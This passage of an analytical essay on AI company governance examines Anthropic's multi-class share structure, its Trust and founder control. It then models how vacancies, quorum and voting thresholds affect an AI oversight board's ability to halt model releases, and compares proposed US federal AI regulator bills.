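| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
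| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. Neither selling more Class A shares nor giving shares away reduces the founders' 50.1%. Each co-founder has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg calculated that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

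Before the listing, preferred shareholders chose the seventh director, Razavi. None of the five classes in the new structure is preferred stock, and Popular AI reports that the Trust and the founders together can now elect every director. If the board again splits three to three, all three directors on the chief executive's side will owe their seats to a group that includes him. Under the old structure, Razavi could have sided with the Trust-elected directors without risking that the founders would vote against him at the next election.

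### Stewards of the mission

Anthropic says the founders' extra votes are needed to keep the company focused on its mission for a long time. Its prospectus describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had stated the purpose more plainly, citing two unnamed people who said the votes would help protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

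This is a reasonable concern for a company that may have to delay a profitable product. Otherwise, shareholders who wanted the money sooner could elect three of the seven directors, and a single vacancy in the Trust's seats would leave the board evenly split.

Critics object that the founders have made themselves very hard to remove. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, pointed out that any four of Founder LLC's seven members can decide how it votes, and that public shareholders must take the founders' suitability on faith. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member and has no say in that decision. The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

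Large investors have fought such arrangements for years, but founders keep adopting them. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the better returns, because founders of unusually promising companies can demand more votes. The figures also can't show whether founders with secure votes take more care with dangerous products.

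Public shareholders' small say is a weaker objection for an oversight board than it would be elsewhere, because shareholders are one of the groups the Trust is supposed to resist. Restraining the founders is the more serious problem. Their share gives them no vote on the Trust's four seats, so four Trust-elected directors could still dismiss Amodei even if all seven founders objected. The directors lose that power while one of the four seats is empty, and public shareholders have no means of restraining the founders in their place.

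### What the employees can decide

Employees may give the founders another way to bypass the Trust, if Mowshowitz is right that the two groups together can overrule it. The prospectus says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions.

How much such a vote would weaken the Trust depends on who can call it and what happens until it is decided. Suppose the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits, could refuse a director chosen by the Trust and send the dispute to the employees. If the seat stayed empty until they voted, the committee could keep out a fourth Trust-elected director and leave the board tied for several weeks, even if it then lost the vote. It would be safer to let the Trust's choice serve until the employees decided.

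Suppose instead that the Trust wanted to remove one of its own directors for siding too often with management. If the committee could refer the removal to the employees, the director would presumably stay in office during the vote. This would help the board keep a quorum, but the director could go on voting against the wishes of the Trust that elected them. Anyone writing a rule for disputed removals therefore has to choose between leaving the seat empty and keeping a director the Trust wants to remove.

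As with charter amendments, the outcome also depends on how votes are counted. Staff who didn't vote would help the Trust if overruling it took a majority of all employee votes, but not if it took a majority of votes cast.

There is a case for asking employees, who know more about the company's models than most shareholders do. Executives would also find it harder to influence thousands of employees than a handful of trustees. An employee vote could also correct a Trust that a small faction had captured, which public shareholders can't do without the founders.

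But employees are not independent of the people the Trust supervises. Managers set their pay, and many employees own stock that would lose value if the board stopped an important release. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave over Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's staff might well judge such a dispute differently, but a formal employee vote would give the same kind of pressure legal force. The vote should at least be secret, so that managers can't learn how anyone voted.

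### When the founders disagree or leave

A majority of the continuing founders decides how Founder LLC votes. If they can't reach a majority, Founder LLC splits its votes in the same proportion as the Class A vote. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of Founder LLC's votes also go in favour, and the proposal passes.

This is a better way to break a tie than the one in the September charter, because the deciding votes come from outside the divided group. It also keeps a deadlock among the founders from blocking elections. Three of six founders can't control the vote alone, but they win if most Class A votes are cast on their side. The drawback is that public shareholders, whose influence the arrangement is meant to limit, decide the questions on which the founders are most divided.

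As founders leave, fewer people are needed for a majority:

| Founders remaining in the LLC | Majority | Can they tie? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| Fewer than 3 for 90 days | The share ends | |

Like a quorum that shrinks with the board, the rule lets fewer people decide as members leave. After four departures, two founders could cast 50.1% of the general vote, and those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister. The share ends when fewer than three founders remain, which limits this risk. But if the share keeps its votes during the 90 days, a single remaining founder could briefly control an election.

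The rule depends on membership of Founder LLC. If founders can stay in the LLC after leaving Anthropic, the share could last long after the seven have stopped running the company. Whether that is desirable depends on how closely former executives follow the company's work. The rule could let an independent-minded founder keep a vote after a quarrel with the chief executive, or it could leave control with people who no longer know what the company is building.

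Once the share ends, Class A holders have the whole general vote and can elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares still have no vote, but they generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. An investor who wanted influence could therefore buy Class N shares and vote them at the next election.

The Trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This overstates its role in one respect, because the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. After those departures, however, the trustees will choose most of the directors who supervise the managers, and there will no longer be a founders' share.

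This makes the Trust's own vacancies more dangerous. After the founders have gone, the three directors elected by ordinary shareholders can tie with the Trust's directors if one of the Trust's four board seats is empty, and outnumber them if two are. A slow search for directors, like the one in 2026, could then give investors control of the board.

### Three-year terms

When the founders' share ends, the board will also become staggered. Reuters reported that its directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms. A board of seven would have one group of three directors and two groups of two.

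As long as the Trust fills all four of its seats, staggering adds little protection against an outside investor, who could win every shareholder election and still hold only three of the seven seats. Staggering helps more if the Trust has vacancies. If each group contains one of the three seats that ordinary shareholders elect, an investor would need two annual elections to win two of them and three to win them all, which would give the Trust time to find new directors.

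Staggering could also weaken the Trust. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause. If the Trust's directors join the three groups and the charter keeps that default, the Trust will lose its power to dismiss them without cause just as it becomes the main check on the company. Anthropic says the Trust can "elect and remove" directors, which suggests that the charter overrides the default, but the removal clause needs to apply after the founders leave.

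One argument for making directors harder to remove at that point is that a narrow majority of trustees could take over the Trust within about a year. If that majority could dismiss directors at will, it could take over the company's board the same day. If directors had three-year terms and could be removed only for cause, the majority would have to wait for the terms of the Trust's directors to end, one or two a year. But the same protection would keep a careless director in office for up to three years, even if a well-functioning Trust wanted to remove them.

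The studies of listed companies give the plan only limited support, because the clearest gains from staggering, in Massachusetts, were mainly at young or research-heavy companies. Anthropic plans to stagger its board only after most of its founders have left, when the company will probably be older and even larger. But it may still depend on long research projects then, which would favour longer terms.

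If staggered elections begin only after the founders' share of the general votes ends, Anthropic will hold annual elections while the founders have a majority of those votes, then make the board harder for shareholders to replace once their votes could matter. This fits the company's wish to protect its mission from shareholders, but it also gives critics a reason to doubt that public investors will ever have the influence that the founders' departure seems to promise.

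### If the Trust's share disappears

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Trust's share, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The founders' share elects all directors other than those the Trust chooses. If there were no Trust-elected directors, the founders would presumably elect the whole board, and after their departure Class A holders would do so:

| Trust's share | Founders' share | Who elects most directors | Who elects the rest |
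|---|---|---|---|
| In force | In force | The Trust | The founders |
| In force | Ended | The Trust | Class A holders |
| Ended | In force | The founders | The founders |
| Ended | Ended | Class A holders | Class A holders |

The people under supervision gain most in the third case, because the founders would choose every director who supervised the two of them running the company. The founders therefore have an interest in the Trust's future, and they may already be able to block any attempt by shareholders to change it.

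Staggered terms would help most in the last case, because an investor would have to win two annual elections to gain a majority. But the fight over Airgas showed that the delay protects the board only if the investor is unwilling to wait.

According to Reuters, the directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Trust's share. But those provisions don't specify who should sit on the board. Only shareholders could sue directors who neglected the public benefit, and by then the shareholders with enough votes to replace the board might be the ones who wanted the directors to neglect it.

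## Testing rules for an AI oversight body on the same departures

Real boards differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of their trouble came from their rules. A hypothetical board makes it possible to keep the departures the same and change only the rules. Suppose a board oversees an AI company and can veto the release of a model. The release does not require the board's approval, so it goes ahead if the board cannot vote.

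### How often the board would lack a quorum

In the simplest model, each seat is empty for a fixed share of the time, *v*, independently of the others. This share is the average time it takes to fill a seat divided by the sum of that time and the average time a member serves. If members serve for four years on average and each search takes a year, *v* is one fifth. That may be too low, since seats on Anthropic's Trust were empty about 30% of the time during its first 38 months.

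On a board of *n* seats that needs *q* members, the chance that too few are in office at a given moment is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) (1 − *v*)ᵏ *v*ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from *k* = 0 to *k* = *q* − 1

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* seats are filled, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose those seats. A five-seat board has a 0.03% chance of having no members in office, a 0.64% chance of having one and a 5.12% chance of having two. If it needs three members for a quorum, it therefore lacks a quorum 5.8% of the time. A nine-seat board that needs five members lacks a quorum 2.0% of the time. A rule that requires four votes out of five authorised seats also fails when exactly three members are in office, so 26% of the time it cannot be met even if everyone agrees.

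Faster searches help more than extra seats. If each search takes six months instead of a year, the five-seat board lacks a quorum only 1.2% of the time, less often than the nine-seat board does with year-long searches.

If the lengths of terms and searches vary randomly around those averages, the five-seat board loses its quorum about once every six and a half years, for four and a half months on average. The nine-seat board loses its quorum about once every twelve years, for just under three months on average. To release a model the board would stop, a company might only have to wait for one of these lapses.

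The model's predictions don't match the records of two of the real bodies. With 30% of its seats empty, Anthropic's Trust should have had fewer than three trustees for about six of those 38 months, but its announcements suggest that it never did. Trustees may have delayed leaving, or searched harder, when only three remained. For the Merit Systems Protection Board, with three seats, a quorum of two and year-long searches, the model predicts an average lapse in quorum of about six and a half months, but the board's lapse lasted five years. The model assumes that someone is always trying to fill the seats.

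The model also assumes that members leave separately. If three resign together, perhaps because the company has ignored them, a five-seat board that needs three members for a quorum loses it even if every seat was full. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has the same size and quorum, lost its quorum when the President dismissed three members. A full nine-seat board would still have six members and could act. But it often has vacancies, and if it had seven members or fewer before the resignations, it would lose its quorum. On the model's figures, that happens in 56% of cases.

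Suppose such a walkout and its immediate aftermath take up 5% of the time a board exists. The five-seat board then lacks a quorum about 10.5% of the time and the nine-seat board 4.7%. The nine-seat board still lacks a quorum less often, but its risk has more than doubled, while the five-seat board's has risen by about four fifths.

### How few allies a faction needs

Suppose a faction wants to control the board. Every member in office attends, everyone outside the faction votes against it, and the two members who leave are from outside the faction. The table shows the fewest allies the faction needs, first with every seat full and then after the two departures. In the "Delaware default" rows, a quorum is a majority of all seats, a majority of those present decides, and a majority of the members in office can fill empty seats.

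| Rule set | Time with too few members to act | Allies needed to pass a motion | Allies needed to block one | Allies needed to choose successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five seats, three yes votes | 5.8% | 3 → 3 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Nine seats, five yes votes | 2.0% | 5 → 5 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 5 |
| Five seats, four yes votes | 26% | 4 → impossible | 2 → 0 | 4 → impossible |
| Five seats, majority of members in office | 0.03% | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
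| Nine seats, majority of members in office | Under 0.001% | 5 → 4 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 4 |
| Five seats, Delaware default | 5.8% | 3 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| Nine seats, Delaware default | 2.0% | 5 → 4 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 4 |

On this board, the company cares most about blocking motions to halt, because a release goes ahead if the motion fails. If a halt takes three yes votes out of five seats, the company needs three allies to block it on a full board but only one after two departures. If a halt instead takes a majority of the members in office, the company needs two allies after those departures, but those two could fill both empty seats with other allies and then hold four of the five.

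The Delaware default makes a board easy to stop and easy to capture. After two departures from a five-seat board, one ally can prevent a halt by staying away, because the other two members are not a quorum. Two allies can appoint two more allies to the empty seats even if the third member stays away, because filling seats does not need a quorum.

Requiring four of five votes protects best against capture but also causes the worst paralysis. After two departures, the three remaining members cannot halt anything. If choosing successors also takes four votes, the board cannot recover without outside help.

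Extra seats add little protection against a faction that is already one vote short of a majority, with two members out of five or four out of nine. If two members leave at random, the faction gains a majority of those remaining when both come from the other side. The chance of this is 30% on the five-seat board and 28% on the nine-seat board. The nine-seat board is harder to capture mainly because a faction must win four seats, rather than two, to come within one vote of a majority.

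### Filling seats faster

Named alternates are the quickest way to fill a seat. If each of the five members has an alternate, and members and alternates are each missing a fifth of the time, a seat goes unrepresented only 4% of the time and the board lacks a quorum 0.06% of the time. Two shared alternates, who can take any seat, are nearly as useful and much cheaper. With them, the board lacks a quorum about 0.5% of the time. They would also keep the board at four people after three members walked out, if the alternates themselves stayed.

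Alternates need pay, security clearance and regular briefings on models they may never vote on, and each one is another person who could leak the company's secrets. If the company chose them, it would gain a friendly vote with each resignation. Even if a neutral party chose them, an appointer who can remove members without cause could dismiss any member whose alternate was more lenient. An alternate should therefore step in after a resignation, illness or death, but not after a dismissal by someone who stands to gain from it.

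A deadline limits how long the search for a new member can take. Suppose the usual appointer has three months, after which another body has one month to choose. Each seat would be empty for at most four months in each cycle, or 7.7% of the time, and the five-seat board would lack a quorum about 0.4% of the time. It would have too few members to meet the four-vote rule 5% of the time, down from 26%.

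The deadline forces a hurried choice, and if it passes, a second body with its own interests makes the appointment. Three months is short, given that Anthropic's search for its first trustees took a year. Members who expect the second body to favour them may also let the deadline pass on purpose. Both bodies could address these problems by agreeing on a list of candidates while no seat is empty, before either knows whose seat will need filling. The list would need regular updating because good candidates take other jobs.

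A holdover clause, which lets members stay past the end of their terms until a successor arrives, is the easiest rule to arrange. If half of all departures happen at the end of a term, then with this clause seats would be empty 10% of the time and the five-seat board would lack a quorum 0.9% of the time. But the clause would not help after a walkout.

A holdover clause also makes the member who stays dependent on the appointer, who can end the holdover at any time by naming a successor, or reward a compliant member by naming nobody. A six-month limit on holdovers would reduce the temptation to do this, but the seat would then be empty if the search took longer. A holdover clause is therefore more useful when combined with a deadline for appointing a successor.

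### What a depleted board may still do

Delaware's rule, under which members short of a quorum can do little except fill the empty seats, would leave the company free to release models while those members look for replacements. It would also let those few members choose the majority of the next board. Their influence would be limited if the new members served temporarily until a full board or an outside body confirmed them, but some good candidates would refuse a seat they might lose within months.

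The charter should also cover what happens to halts already in force when the board loses its quorum. If they lapse, a company under a halt has a reason to encourage members to resign. If they continue, the company may wait months with nobody able to hear its case. A reasonable compromise is to keep the halt in force but let a named outside body, such as a panel of retired judges with technical advisers, hear an appeal after sixty days.

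An emergency power that lets any two members halt a model for fourteen days, with or without a quorum, would deal with new releases. The five-seat board has fewer than two members 0.7% of the time, while it falls short of a quorum of three 5.8% of the time. If three members of a full board walked out, the remaining two could still halt a dangerous release.

Fourteen days may be too short to restore a quorum. Letting the two members renew the halt without limit would give them a permanent veto, but if they cannot renew it at all, the company only has to wait for it to expire. They could renew it once while they fill a seat, and the body that hears appeals could decide on any further extension. The company would then lose up to four weeks on a safe model, which could be expensive in a market where competitors release new models every few weeks.

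### Fewer votes to halt than to resume

The number of votes needed for a halt should depend on how often members make each kind of error. Suppose members err independently, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a safe model for a dangerous one and a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model. The table shows what a five-seat board would do with all its members, and with the three who remain after two leave.

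| Votes needed to halt | Full board halts a safe model | Full board halts a dangerous model | Three remaining members halt a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 91% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 68% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 34% | 0% |

With these invented error rates, two votes is a good threshold. Lowering the threshold from three votes to two makes the full board much more likely to stop a dangerous model, and the two-vote rule wrongly stops only about one safe model in 44. A one-vote threshold stops almost every dangerous model but also nearly a quarter of the safe ones. A low threshold also helps most when the board is short of members.

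Real members see the same evidence, much of it from the company, so their errors are not independent. If all five miss a danger for the same reason, no threshold will help. Shared errors would make the differences between the rows smaller, but a low threshold would still make it easier for one or two well-informed members to act on a doubt the others do not share.

A higher threshold for resuming keeps a halt from being lifted too easily. If a halt takes two votes and resuming takes three, a company with two allies on a full board of five can neither prevent a halt nor end one. After two departures, the company needs all three remaining members to agree before it can release the model.

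Once a halt is in force, the company therefore wants every seat filled by someone friendly to it, as it would under an approval requirement. This is a reason to keep the company out of appointments. An appointer who dislikes the company could also leave seats empty to prolong a halt, so split thresholds work better with a binding deadline for appointments.

The threshold for resuming should not be too high. If resuming required four votes on a five-seat board, the board would be unable to get them 26% of the time, and the company might spend those months lobbying to abolish it. Two determined members could also use repeated halts as a bargaining tool. The charter could require new evidence before anyone halts the same model a second time.

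These remedies reinforce one another. With two shared alternates and no seat empty for more than four months, the modeled chance of having fewer than three people available is about 0.005%. That figure is far too small to believe, because the model leaves out what would then be the main dangers, which are events that would affect all seven people at once, such as a cut in the board's funding or a change to its charter.

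### Published proposals

Proposals for overseeing AI companies have mostly focused on an overseer's powers. An early exception is *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), which covers five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. It breaks each choice into narrower questions and lists options, so a company could use it to draw up a charter. Membership and decision-making appear as separate choices, but a departure can affect both, because a voting rule that suits nine members may be impossible to satisfy with five.

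The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up. A shortage of evaluators would therefore have the same effect as a missing quorum on a board with a veto, even if no official were dismissed.

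*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed stronger rules, with a regulator that sets binding safety standards for a handful of large developers. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Such a clause makes Congress reconsider rules that may have become outdated. It also lets opponents end the oversight by blocking the renewal vote, much as the United States stopped the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking appointments. Congress could keep the review without that risk by requiring a vote in the ninth year and leaving the rules in force until it took place.

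### Who would lead a federal AI regulator

Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers each would grant. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and contains no binding federal safety standards.

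The comparison does not cover how the heads of these regulators would be chosen, removed or replaced. The announcement of the SAFE draft, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but it does not cover these matters either.

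The July version of Trahan's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte co-led, was more specific. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". According to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), this official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that check developers' safety work. An earlier draft would have let the Secretary choose the director of CAISI, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*.

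*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post about the July text, pointed out that only this one line among the definitions established the office. Every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The line also sets no term and does not limit removal. In American law, whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them unless a statute provides otherwise, so the Secretary could presumably remove an Under Secretary at will and name a successor the same day.

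In the model's terms, this is a board with one seat. If each head served four years and the Secretary took two months to replace them, the post would be empty 4% of the time, less often than the five-seat board lacks a quorum. A single head could not deadlock, and no senator could keep the post empty. But one appointment would be enough to capture it. A commission would be harder to capture, though the difference is smaller since the Supreme Court let the President dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause.

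The July bill gave its strongest power to the Secretary rather than the new Under Secretary. In an emergency, and after consulting the Under Secretary, the Secretary could order a developer to suspend training, release or internal use of a model. If the Under Secretary's post were vacant, the Secretary could probably still issue the order, but a developer might argue in court that it was invalid without the consultation. Naming a deputy to consult instead would remove that argument.

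The July text let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. A single official who sided with the industry could therefore release some companies from the law, and a successor might be unable to bring them back. Split thresholds would instead make it harder to loosen the rules than to tighten them.

The bill also gave the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to write several sets of rules, even if the post was still vacant. The earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. According to the LessWrong post, the July bill had no equivalent, and the office would probably be unprepared. Even an Under Secretary in post from the first day could therefore miss every deadline.

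The MONITOR Act requires approval for releases, so a vacancy at the regulator could delay them. Under the SAFE draft, the government has to step in to block a model, so a vacancy could help a company. The SAFE draft gives that power to the Commerce Secretary, which makes a vacancy below the Secretary matter less, but the Secretary still depends on the regulator's staff to recognise a dangerous model. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the decision to stop a model would depend largely on one official whom the President can dismiss.
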